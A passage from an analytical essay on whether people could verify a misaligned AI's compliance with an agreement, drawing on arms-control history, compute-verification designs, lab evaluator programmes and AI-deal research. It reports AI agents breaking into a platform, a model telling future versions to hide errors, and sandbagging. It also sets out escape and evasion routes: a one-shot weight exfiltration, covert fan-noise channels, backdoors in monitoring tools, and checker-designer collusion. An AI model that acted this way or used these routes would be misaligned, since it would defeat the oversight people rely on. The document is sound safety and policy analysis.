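Scher and colleagues would look for chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity data, inspections of suspect sites and whistleblowers. A large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. Baker mentions that analysts searching for uranium enrichment plants can look for roofs where snow does not settle, and this would presumably work for data centres too. Under the data-centre agreement, satellites and power data could reveal a thirteenth site about as large as each of the other twelve.

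Photographs and power readings would reveal little about anything smaller. A server with eight high-end chips draws around ten kilowatts, too little to notice in the load of any commercial data centre, and the building would look the same as before the AI rented space in it. Even at a large site, inspectors cannot tell from a photograph or a power reading whether the computers are running an undeclared copy of the AI or rendering an animated film.

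Chip records would be more useful. If manufacturers gave each chip a permanent number and reported every sale, inspectors could work out how many chips had gone missing. If 2,000 were missing and each copy of the AI needed eight, at most 250 undeclared copies could be running on them. A limit like this fits Nitze's standard because it bounds the size of a possible violation without requiring anyone to find each copy.

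The limit has a gap, however, because the AI could rent or break into chips that are recorded under somebody else's name. The Soviets could hide only missiles they had built. Closing the gap would require cloud companies to know who their customers were and what they were running, and it would also require tips. Baker found that in three of the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities, it did so mainly or entirely because intelligence agencies had told it where to look.

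### Inventories and workload logs

The data exchange for an AI would include an inventory of the chips at each of the dozen sites, which the company could compile without the AI's help. It would also include a log of workloads, the jobs the chips run, such as answering a customer's question or training a model. The log matters most for the running time the AI receives for its own purposes, because people have not chosen those jobs.

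Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes the most detailed method for testing such a log. It describes a system for two rival states, in which one runs a data centre and the other checks it.

1. Small devices called network taps sit on the links between the AI servers and the outside world and copy everything that passes.
2. Each tap turns the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes and gives away nothing about the contents. The checking state receives only the hashes.
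3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which traffic belongs to which job.
4. Later, the checking state picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed computing area inside the facility.
5. Computers belonging to each side rerun the job, compare the result with the recorded one, and test it against the agreed rules. Only a verdict in an agreed format leaves the building.

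Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, had worked out the first two steps in April.

As with the warhead inspections, the operator has to commit to an account before it learns what the inspectors will examine. If a share s of the jobs breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks miss every one of them is (1 − s)^n. If one job in a hundred breaks the rules, 300 checks would miss them all about 5 percent of the time. That figure is almost the same whether the site runs a million jobs a day or a billion. The calculation assumes that an auditor recognises a bad job on seeing it.

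Random checks suit violations that go on for a while, such as an AI using some of its computing time to train a smaller imitation of itself. They are nearly useless against a violation that happens once. If the AI sent its weights out of the building in a single job among ten million, 300 random checks would have a 0.003 percent chance of picking that job. People would have to guard against this by monitoring the volume of all outgoing traffic, which is possible in principle because the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more.

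*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of Cankaya's design, also explains why imperfect checks might be enough. It borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, meaning a cheat who needs to stay hidden. Cheating does not pay for such a party if

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

A covert attacker loses the first time a check catches it, while an open one can keep trying. The AI counterparty's losses would include the money left in the fund, its share of running time, and probably its copies in the dozen data centres. An AI that hoped to gain twice as much by escaping would try even if detection were certain. So the argument applies only to an AI that values the agreement highly and still has to hide any violation.

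Checking one's own AI is simpler than checking a rival state in one respect. Much of Cankaya's design keeps the operator's secrets from the other side, whereas a company could record all of its own AI's traffic without hashes. But the design also assumes that each side has computers it trusts. In the data-centre agreement, the company would need machines, software and staff that the AI had not been able to influence, and it may have few left if it uses the AI for its own programming.

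Inspectors would also immediately face hashes that fail to match, which might mean cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Treating every mismatch as a breach would soon make the agreement collapse, but ignoring mismatches would let the AI hide cheating among them. The working draft proposes that both sides learn the usual error rates in advance and agree on steps of investigation that end in a definite finding. New START's inspectors handled broken seals in a similar way.

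Even a log that passed every audit would show only that the chips ran the jobs the AI had declared. The AI might still have hidden a message to another copy of itself in an innocent-looking answer, and the log would not reveal it.

### Visits and seals

The taps work only if all traffic goes through them, which someone has to check in person. An inspector at one of the dozen sites could check the chips' serial numbers against the inventory, examine the seals on the racks, and trace the cables to find any that bypass a tap. The working draft also calls for cameras, sensors or guards, because seals alone would probably not hold against a very capable attacker. It describes optical parts that split a beam of light or let it travel only one way, and that contain no electronics to tamper with. Inspectors could remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

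Cankaya chose such simple parts because researchers had spent three decades trying to build electronic devices for checking nuclear warheads that both sides could trust, and had succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Building such devices would be at least as hard with an AI that knows more about chips than its inspectors do.

For sites that are not on the list, the closest precedent is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. As Wasil and colleagues describe it, one state can ask for an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. A similar power over commercial data centres would let inspectors follow up a suspicious power reading or a tip. Every government whose territory might hold a copy of the AI would have to agree to it. The inspectors might still learn little, since an encrypted file of weights looks like any other encrypted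 file. They would have to persuade the owner to decrypt it, and the owner might not know what it was.

### Resident inspectors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent evaluators working inside AI companies are a rough counterpart to the American monitors at Votkinsk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to bring such evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised the same, with "employee-like access" to internal systems. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

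Evaluators had been asking for this. They had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also start running itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with its successor's training, long before any outsider saw it.

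Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already ran a joint business group with the firm, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

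The METR team has six people. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. By comparison, Votkinsk had up to 30 monitors for the exits of a single factory.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with a first phase involving four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good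 results. Goodfire will study the model's internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI approved, although it can ask for others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

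*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the rules on what Apollo may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz was glad the programme exists but thought it plainly did not meet the September pledge.

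While OpenAI was still finalising the contracts, it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

These evaluators are testing a company's claims about its models, not an AI's compliance with an agreement. But Apollo's third and fourth questions come close to checking compliance. Apollo will ask whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. In the data-centre agreement, a resident team with that job could report whether the AI's copies had tried to get round the taps or start undeclared jobs. However, the OpenAI pilot covers only agreed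 models and periods, and a resident team sees only what happens inside the company, as the monitors at Votkinsk saw only the factory where they were stationed.

The evaluators' experience also supports Panda's point about politics. Soviet officials restricted inspectors to protect Soviet secrets, and here the AI's owner restricts the evaluators. Even a company that wants its AI to comply may want to keep outsiders away from its code, staff and mistakes, and the AI could benefit from that without doing anything itself.

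### What no Cold War inspector had

People checking an AI would have three advantages that American inspectors never had with the Soviet Union. The most obvious is that they own the buildings. The company could rebuild a data centre so that every cable was in plain view, without negotiating a protocol first. This advantage lasts only while people run the site. If the AI comes to manage the door locks, the repair schedule and the monitoring software, the company will still own the site but will get most of its information about it from the AI.

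People can also hold a copy of the other party. They can save versions of the model throughout its training and examine them later, which is a little like interviewing the Soviet general staff of 1975, as it was then, in 1985. They can look inside the network, as Goodfire does, or give a copy a fake chance to break the agreement and watch what it does. The copy is a good stand-in only while it stays similar to the running AI, and an instance that keeps training or builds up a long memory will drift away from it. The test also depends on the copy believing that the chance is real. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of evaluation affects how they behave.

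Finally, people can ask the AI the same question thousands of times. A Soviet official would remember the first interview and prepare for the second, but a fresh instance of a model remembers nothing of earlier interviews, so an inspector can vary the wording, question many instances separately and compare their answers. This advantage weakens if the instances can leave each other messages. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found its model GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from the user. Even without messages, instances with the same weights may arrive at the same lie.

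None of the three advantages applies to a copy running on an unlisted machine. People cannot enter the building or question the copy, and the version they hold becomes a less reliable guide to the escaped copy as that copy keeps learning. In the example, the company already suspects that a few copies have escaped, so the advantages may be lost for those copies before anyone signs an agreement. For such copies, the case for using Cold War methods depends on tracking the world's chips. Cankaya's working draft leaves undeclared data centres out of its scope, but describes them as a very important problem whose solutions seem more political than technical.

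## The case that a cleverer party cannot be checked

Even if people could track the world's chips, the AI might out-think them. The best-known sceptic on this point is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who in 2022 published a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from AI far more capable than people. He doubts that people could check the AI itself, though some MIRI staff evidently think governments could check each other, since the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues came from the institute.

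### Agreements that depend on reading a mind

In number 34 on his list, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot take part in agreements among superintelligences because humans cannot reason reliably about their code. If there were twenty superintelligences with different goals, he would expect them to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners can each inform on the other or stay silent. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Informing saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will inform,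 although both would prefer that both stay silent.

Researchers at MIRI found a way for programs that can read each other's code to cooperate safely. Their program FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, so it cannot be cheated as long as its proofs are sound. They proved that any two copies of FairBot cooperate, even if the copies are written in different languages.

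People cannot run this test on an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone buying a used car who cannot tell a working car from a broken one. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller wants $8,000, so the buyer should pay only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. But a seller who notices that the buyer cannot tell the difference will bring out a broken car. Similarly, an AI might keep its promises to anyone who could detect a false one, and break its promises to people.

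They think this would ruin even a deal that both sides badly wanted. In their example, a reckless company is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and a rival company's AI. The rival's AI has strong reason to offer its developers a binding promise in return for its release. But the developers could not tell whether the promise would hold once the AI became a superintelligence, and the AI itself might be wrong about that.

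This argument defeats the data-centre agreement only if people have no useful evidence except the AI's own mind and the AI can break its promise with little consequence. The first condition did not hold in the Cold War, when inspectors could count missiles. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on the second. They argue that nobody could punish a superintelligence, and they compare its position to that of the European powers that broke treaties with Native American nations once those nations could no longer resist.

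They concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their training has taught them to talk like honourable people. But they regard the smarter system that such an AI becomes as a different party, much as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. The data-centre agreement could partly address this by forbidding the AI to train itself further. Inspectors would then have to look for training runs as well as copies.

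One reply is that AIs whose abilities grow slowly would develop under human law, and might keep using it because everyone around them already relied on it. That might hold while they need people, but once they no longer did, they could agree on new rules among themselves.

Another reply is that an AI could represent people in such agreements. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) records the views of eight Google DeepMind researchers on Yudkowsky's list. The only written comment on number 34 came from a respondent who rated it "unclear" and doubted that joining such an agreement was much harder than the general problem of building an AI that accepts human correction. If people had an AI like that, it could read the other systems' code for them. The argument would then depend on whether they could build one, and if they are negotiating with a misaligned AI,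 they have presumably failed at least once.

### No neutron count for a model

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz argue that AI lacks anything like the physical measurements on which treaties relied. Their example is an inspector holding a neutron detector against a canister at a former SS-20 base, who did not need to be cleverer than the Soviet officer standing beside it. They add that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. If two governments signed a treaty and each let its own AI help with military decisions, they argue, nobody would have a way to detect one of the AIs deceiving its own government and attacking against orders.

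They also imagine an AI in a nuclear command system that shows its operators flawless logs of security checks and of messages exchanged with an ally. Its actual reasoning ignores the ally's confirmation, and it recommends a first strike. The neutron test took a lot of effort to cheat, but a model can produce a reassuring log or answer with almost no effort. Some models already behave differently when they recognise a test.

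The comparison with nuclear weapons is a little unfair, though. A neutron count showed how many warheads a missile could carry, not what Moscow would do with it. That was enough because the number of warheads limited the damage the missile could do. Chips limit an AI in a similar way, and Fujimoto and Benz themselves propose that inspectors could measure computing power, at least for military systems. They suspect that computing power tracks danger more closely in those systems than in AI generally, and they ask for experiments to find out.

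Their argument therefore works best against promises about conduct, such as a promise never to deceive the company or sabotage its research. The data-centre agreement mostly avoids such promises, but it still faces part of the problem because a file of weights gives off no radiation for a detector to pick up. Fujimoto and Benz draw a parallel with biological weapons. They attribute the failure to agree on verification there to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. They expect military AI to be harder still, partly because software is intangible.

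### Ways of cheating that nobody listed

The designers of an inspection regime can guard only against tricks they have thought of. New START's negotiators anticipated tampered receivers, doctored neutron detectors and objects that only looked like warheads, and they wrote a rule for each. They could be fairly sure they had thought of most tricks because engineers on both sides knew the same physics.

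Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI would search options that people do not, so nobody could foresee them all. He gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century who is shown the design of an air conditioner and studies every part, but still can't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then. He thinks such surprises are most likely to involve the human mind, since people understand it so poorly. An AI might therefore get past the inspectors by manipulating them, without touching the taps on the cables.

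He thinks the problem begins before superintelligence. In number 30 he writes that people could not guarantee they had understood all the effects of a plan, even one from a hostile human as clever as themselves.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022) that in virtually every field of research, checking a piece of work is much easier than producing it. This is a good reply where the AI hands something over, such as a proof, a design or one of its logged jobs, because an auditor can check these without being able to produce them. Random sampling and some kinds of mathematical proof go further by letting a weak checker test a claim without understanding whoever made it. But Christiano's point gives little help with an undeclared copy of the AI, because the auditor has nothing to check.

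The eight DeepMind researchers were divided in roughly this way. Yudkowsky's points about the AI's wider range of options and the weakness of human operators were among those they agreed with most. His point 30 was among the most controversial, and one researcher rejected it, arguing that verification is easier than generation. The survey is thin evidence because it covered eight people at one company. The researchers also reported that they often accepted a statement but disagreed about how much danger followed from it.

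A way of cheating that inspectors don't know about also has to work well enough to matter. Suppose the AI discovered that it could send signals out of a data centre, unmonitored, by varying the pitch of the cooling fans at a thousand bits an hour. Sending 200 gigabytes of weights would take more than 180,000 years, so the AI could not escape this way. But it could send a twenty-character password to an outside accomplice in about ten minutes. Inspectors who cannot list every channel can still limit the large ones, but they have little hope of stopping a short message.

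An AI that got a copy of itself out would need chips, electricity and money to run it, and people could watch for each of those. Yudkowsky imagines an AI avoiding such checks by emailing DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins from them, then persuading or bribing somebody to mix the proteins into the first stage of a microscopic factory. Such an AI would soon need nothing that an inspector was counting. One of the DeepMind researchers agreed that a system with "sufficiently high" abilities could take over in some such way, but remarked that the claim depended heavily on that qualifier.

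### Tools that the inspectors did not make

In the 1980s the United States found that its new embassy building in Moscow was full of listening devices. Soviet workers had cast parts of the structure off site, where no American was watching. Searching for every device was hopeless, so the Americans eventually rebuilt the top floors with their own workers and materials.

The AI's inspectors could similarly end up relying on tools built by the party they are inspecting. AI companies estimate that their own models now write a large share of their code, though that share doesn't measure how much a model could hide in it. The same models could easily write the software that reads the network taps, stores the logs and picks the random samples, and produce the analysis that officials use to interpret those samples. In the data-centre agreement, the AI under inspection might have written some of this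 software before anyone suspected it.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the argument furthest. They argue that if an AI offered people tools for detecting its lies, people would not know whether the tools worked. An AI that was not very clever might be mistaken about its own future behaviour, and one clever enough to build strong safeguards would also be clever enough to leave itself a way round them.

Using a different AI as the inspector may not help. Yudkowsky describes two AIs with different secret goals, one of which checks the other's designs. The designer could commit to sharing its gains with any checker that let a harmful design through. The checker could verify the commitment and accept, without people being able to follow what had happened. He thinks sufficiently intelligent systems would probably act together as a single party. One of the DeepMind researchers agreed that very intelligent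 systems were unlikely to play any game their human designers intended. Another disagreed if the claim covered debate, a method in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge.

New START suggests a partial remedy. Its inspectors tested Russian receivers at known points before relying on them. People could similarly test a lie detector for AI on models deliberately trained to keep a secret. They could then reject any tool that missed the planted secrets and place some trust in one that found them. Even a tool that passed could contain a flaw that only the AI under inspection knew how to trigger.

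The argument from dependence therefore holds only if people have no independent way to check their tools and no trusted starting point from which to rebuild them. A company could keep such a starting point by storing an old model from before the suspected misalignment, or by paying human programmers to write the monitoring software on machines that no AI had touched. This would be slow and expensive, like building the embassy's new floors, but it would not require a scientific breakthrough. It would be much cheaper to do before signing an agreement than afterwards.

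### When fighting costs the AI almost nothing

Goldstein excludes dramatically stronger AIs from his paper on war between AI and humanity, and his model shows why. In the model, two sides divide resources worth 1, and a war would destroy a share *d* of them. A side that would win with probability *p* expects *p* × (1 − *d*) from fighting. If the odds are even and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 0.4.

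Suppose instead that the AI would win 999 times in 1,000 and that the war would destroy only a thousandth of the pot. The AI would expect about 0.998 of the pot from fighting, so people could bargain for at most 0.002. Goldstein compares such an AI to people who step on ant-hills.

Inspection stops being useful at about the same point. Under Cankaya's condition for deterring a hidden cheat, even certain detection does not deter a cheater who loses almost nothing by being caught. People would learn that the AI had broken the agreement but be unable to do anything about it.

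### How large a lead each argument needs

Of these arguments, the argument from dependence requires the smallest advantage in ability over the inspectors, and perhaps none. In 2024, somebody who had spent about two years becoming a trusted volunteer on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, hid a back door in it. An engineer found it only because he noticed logins taking about half a second longer than they should. As far as anyone knows, the attacker was human. An AI of ordinary programming ability, working on thousands of pieces of software at once, could do the same to its inspectors' tools.

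The lack of a physical signal is a problem at any level of ability, since nobody can reliably read a weak model's intentions either. A weak model is worse at exploiting this. Better methods of looking inside models could remove the problem without making people any cleverer.

Unknown ways of cheating become more dangerous as the AI's lead over its inspectors grows. An AI somewhat better than its inspectors would mostly find kinds of flaws that security engineers already understand, such as a bug in a tap's software. Inspectors could fix each flaw after discovering it, unless its first use was decisive. Yudkowsky's air conditioner example assumes a far greater lead, because the inspectors would not understand the trick even after seeing it.

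Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments about broken promises, and Goldstein's limit, apply fully only to an AI that people can no longer punish. Even critics of Yudkowsky accept them in that case. Christiano, for example, disagrees with much of Yudkowsky's list, but he sees very little chance that people would keep meaningful control of their future if incredibly powerful misaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere.

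People would therefore need to know how large the AI's lead was, which is hard to measure. Goldstein points out that nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into the odds of winning a conflict. Yudkowsky adds that an AI could hide how capable it was.

Christiano thinks AI systems would find it difficult to hide their abilities, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, and this training would weed out any that held back. He also expects abilities to grow gradually, but he does not expect much time to pass between weak systems and very strong ones. The fund in the data-centre agreement pays out over years, so people who could enforce the agreement when they signed it might lose that ability before the last payment.

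## The case for agreeing only on what can be checked

If nobody can measure how far an AI is ahead of its inspectors, people can avoid promises that depend on knowing this. They would work out what they can check and ask the AI for little beyond that. This view is most common among researchers who study deals with misaligned AIs, many of whom work at or with Redwood Research. They accept that people could not check some of what they most want from an AI, but do not think this rules out an agreement about the rest.

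They also don't think the AI has to be a person in any deep sense. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, said in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI need only act as though it can make deals. If an offer changes what the AI does, it doesn't matter for this purpose whether the AI has inner experiences.

### Evidence, work and restraint

The researchers separate promises by when people could check them. Immediate verification means testing what the AI delivers before people give the AI what they promised, or soon afterwards. Later verification means waiting months or years, until better tools exist or the consequences have appeared. The three kinds of thing people might want from a misaligned AI differ greatly in how soon anyone could check them.

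Evidence of misalignment is the easiest to check. Suppose a model has been failing a hard programming test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In return for a payment, it retakes the test with no further training and scores far higher. A model cannot fake an ability it lacks, so the second score shows that the first was misleading. A list of back doors that the model has hidden in the company's software is about as easy to check, because an engineer can try each one.

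Other evidence is more ambiguous. If the AI reveals a phrase that makes its other copies misbehave, the phrase may be a signal the copies had agreed on, or a trick the AI invented to earn the payment. A confession of planning a takeover, without other evidence, would convince few people, since models produce strange outputs when given strange prompts.

Supplying evidence also takes little effort from the AI, because one copy can do it in one conversation. A commenter on Redwood Research's post thought that learning the AI is misaligned would account for a larger share of the benefit than the post suggested, partly because people might then be too frightened to deploy it widely.

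Paying for evidence creates problems. Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each proof of its past scheming might scheme, save the evidence and sell it. Paying only for acts that predate the offer would help, if people could tell when the acts took place. Redwood worries that an AI that had never done anything wrong might accept a deal, and suggests paying only if the AI was scheming and can help. An AI could also reveal an old plot while hiding a current one. That matters little if the aim is to persuade officials that the danger is real, but a lot if engineers use the examples to train the next model.

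At least one small trial has used real money. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, to see whether it would then stop deceiving them. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and that the researchers paid. However, offering money made no more difference than offering a chance to take the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. So an offer can lead a model to voice an objection it would otherwise hide, but it is not clear that the payment is the reason.

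The second thing people might want is useful work, and some of it, such as finding a security hole or writing a formal proof, is easy to check. Research on how to align a more powerful AI is much harder to judge. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper on paying misaligned AIs to cooperate, warns that an AI could hand over a plan that looks sound but eventually lets it take control. It suggests examining a few parts of the work in great depth, having a different AI criticise the work in a debate, and paying only once people can judge the result. People might also need only a limited amount of good work. A month of honest research could be used to train a replacement model, but people would still have to recognise which research was honest.

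Finally, people might want the AI to promise not to attempt a takeover. The AI would have nothing to deliver, and almost every copy would have to keep the promise in every situation that matters for as long as the agreement lasts. Transformer says this promise seems impossible to verify. It also asks whether a deal made with one chat instance would bind the others at all.

People can make part of this promise testable. If the AI points out a flaw in the system that controls access to the servers, the company can fix it and confirm the fix. But nobody can confirm that the AI knew of no others. The data-centre agreement has the same difficulty because it consists mostly of promises of restraint, although counting chips makes them partly checkable.

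### Paying after a later check

The researchers do not want to rule out every promise that people cannot check immediately. Under Redwood's escrow scheme, both the check and most of the payment would wait until the world has settled down after advanced AI arrives. The company would store the model's weights and records of its important conversations and actions. Later, people with better tools and AI systems they trust would examine whether the model had sabotaged its work, held back useful ideas or attacked the company. The trustees would release the money according to the findings.

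Redwood thinks an AI might keep even an unverifiable promise on these terms, because the deal gives the AI a stake in a future that people control. Redwood concedes that the deal fails if the AI strongly prefers to have its resources now.

Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) describes a similar deal, in which an AI is safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and is paid afterwards. Before paying, people would have to verify that the AI had complied and would spend the money acceptably. Nardo lists how to verify compliance as an open problem. One commenter wanted no payment until people could reliably detect dangerous AIs, and thought too much could go wrong if they paid in 2029. Nardo replied that small, harmless payments sooner would set a useful precedent, such as a $100 gift to a malaria charity at Claude's request.

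*Risk-Averse AIs* works out how much a delayed payment would have to be. It considers an AI trained so that each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last, with the value of *w* dollars given by

1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

On this scale, $100 is worth about 0.63, and not even the whole universe is worth more than 1. Suppose the AI thinks a takeover would succeed half the time, which makes an attempt worth 0.5. It also thinks that people would pay what they owe 51 percent of the time. It then prefers to cooperate if

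0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5,

where *x* is the payment. This requires about $394. If the AI has to wait five years while people check its research, and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, it requires about $633.

An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe for the same promise. The paper's calculation also fails if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. If it sees only a 49 percent chance of being paid, no sum is enough. Nobody knows yet whether training can reliably produce an AI with these preferences, but the paper suggests methods developers could try.

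Another weakness of delay is that people can examine the records later only if they are still in charge. A later check would catch an AI that cheated in small ways or tried to take control and failed, but an AI that took control would never face the check. The prospect of a check therefore deters an AI only to the extent that the AI doubts it would succeed.

### A promise worth 100

Suppose people would gain 100 if an AI made no attempt to gain control of its data centres for a year, and that it would make one without a deal. Nobody can see whether it is preparing to. People think there is a 20 percent chance that the AI would keep a promise not to try. They pay 10 whether or not it complies, because they cannot tell whether it did, so the deal is worth 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 to them.

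People could instead buy twenty working security holes for the same price of 10. These are worth only 30, but engineers can test them in a day, and people pay only if the holes work. If the AI has an 80 percent chance of delivering, this deal is worth 0.8 × (30 − 10) = 16.

Now suppose people check the larger promise later and discover half of breaches before paying. The prospect of losing the money might raise the chance of compliance to 40 percent. People would then pay 70 percent of the time: 40 percent because the AI complied and 30 percent because they missed a breach.

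| Deal | Worth if kept | Chance AI keeps it | Expected payment | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover attempt, paid regardless | 100 | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| No takeover attempt, paid after a later check | 100 | 40% | 7 | 33 |
| Twenty security holes, paid on delivery | 30 | 80% | 8 | 16 |

The small promise is better than the large one if nobody can ever check the large one, but worse if people can check it later. This result depends heavily on the 20 and 40 percent figures, which nobody has a good way to estimate. Even without any check, the large promise would be better if people thought the chance of compliance was above 26 percent.

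People could have both, but they might become less careful after signing the larger deal. An agreement that nobody can check may be worse than none if people act as though the AI were keeping it. If the company dropped some of its monitoring, and a breach then did it 15 more in harm, the first deal in the table would be worth 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −2.

### What the nuclear treaties left out

Governments often limited nuclear treaties to what they could check. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Each side could detect large explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, but an underground test could look like a small earthquake on a seismograph. To tell them apart, the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Khrushchev offered three at most. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned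 tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground testing legal. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to explode more than a thousand nuclear devices underground.

The treaty did little to slow the development of new weapons, but it largely ended the radioactive fallout from testing them, which had been getting into milk and children's teeth. So the part the negotiators could check was valuable in itself, although it was not what they had set out to get.

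SALT I was a similar compromise that capped launchers but not warheads, and the data-centre agreement could develop the same kind of gap. If the AI learned to run each copy on half as many chips, it could run twice as many copies at the dozen sites without adding any chips. People would need a separate limit on the number of copies, or a rule that lowered the chip limit as the AI became more efficient.

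A complete ban can be easier to check than a ceiling. Under the INF Treaty, once both sides had destroyed their missiles, any banned missile an inspector found was a violation, so inspectors didn't need to count them. The promise to keep no undeclared copies has the same advantage, since finding one copy on an unlisted server would show a violation.

Negotiators sometimes put promises they could not check outside the treaty. START I did not limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to verify such a limit. Instead, each side separately declared that it would deploy no more than 880. The declarations were politically binding, but inspectors did not check them. A promise by an AI not to seek power could be handled the same way. The AI would make the promise openly, but nobody would relax a safeguard or release a payment because of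 it.

### Whether the checkable promises are enough

The most serious objection is that people would bargain for promises they can check while the danger comes from somewhere else. In the worked example, if preventing a takeover attempt is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the unobservable promise is worth more than the twenty security holes once the chance of compliance exceeds 2.6 percent. When the possible loss is very large, even a poor chance of preventing it can be worth more than a small, certain benefit.

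Redwood argues that a checkable promise from one AI can prevent a catastrophe caused by another. In its scenario, an AI company uses a model called CoCo-Q for nearly all its programming in March 2028. CoCo-Q is misaligned but too weak to take over, so it mostly does its job while quietly sabotaging some safety research. The company's leaders see no major incident and continue. In December they deploy CoCo-R, a stronger misaligned model, which eventually leads to a takeover. Redwood thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have averted this, because the company would have learned that its training methods were producing schemers.

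CoCo-Q might accept because it has few better options. A successor will probably replace it and may not share its goals, and a more powerful AI would not have agreed in advance to reward it. Redwood compares CoCo-Q to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying the city in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful.

This answer requires the company to act on what it learns. A company that pays CoCo-Q for proof of misalignment and then deploys CoCo-R anyway has gained very little. The answer also works less well for the data-centre agreement, because the company there already knows that its AI is misaligned and needs to find out where the escaped copies are.

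The AI could disclose the addresses of its copies, and people could check each one. They could not confirm that the list was complete, but every copy they found would be one fewer at large. A sensible agreement would probably start by rewarding the AI for disclosing addresses.

### An AI that knows what its auditors can check

An AI could also sabotage the parts of its useful work that people could not check. *Risk-Averse AIs* lists the AI's uncertainty about which parts those are among its remedies for work that is hard to judge, since an AI that was unsure might work honestly on everything. But the AIs most worth paying would be experts in AI research, so they would know how good their auditors' methods were and which work they could sabotage without being caught.

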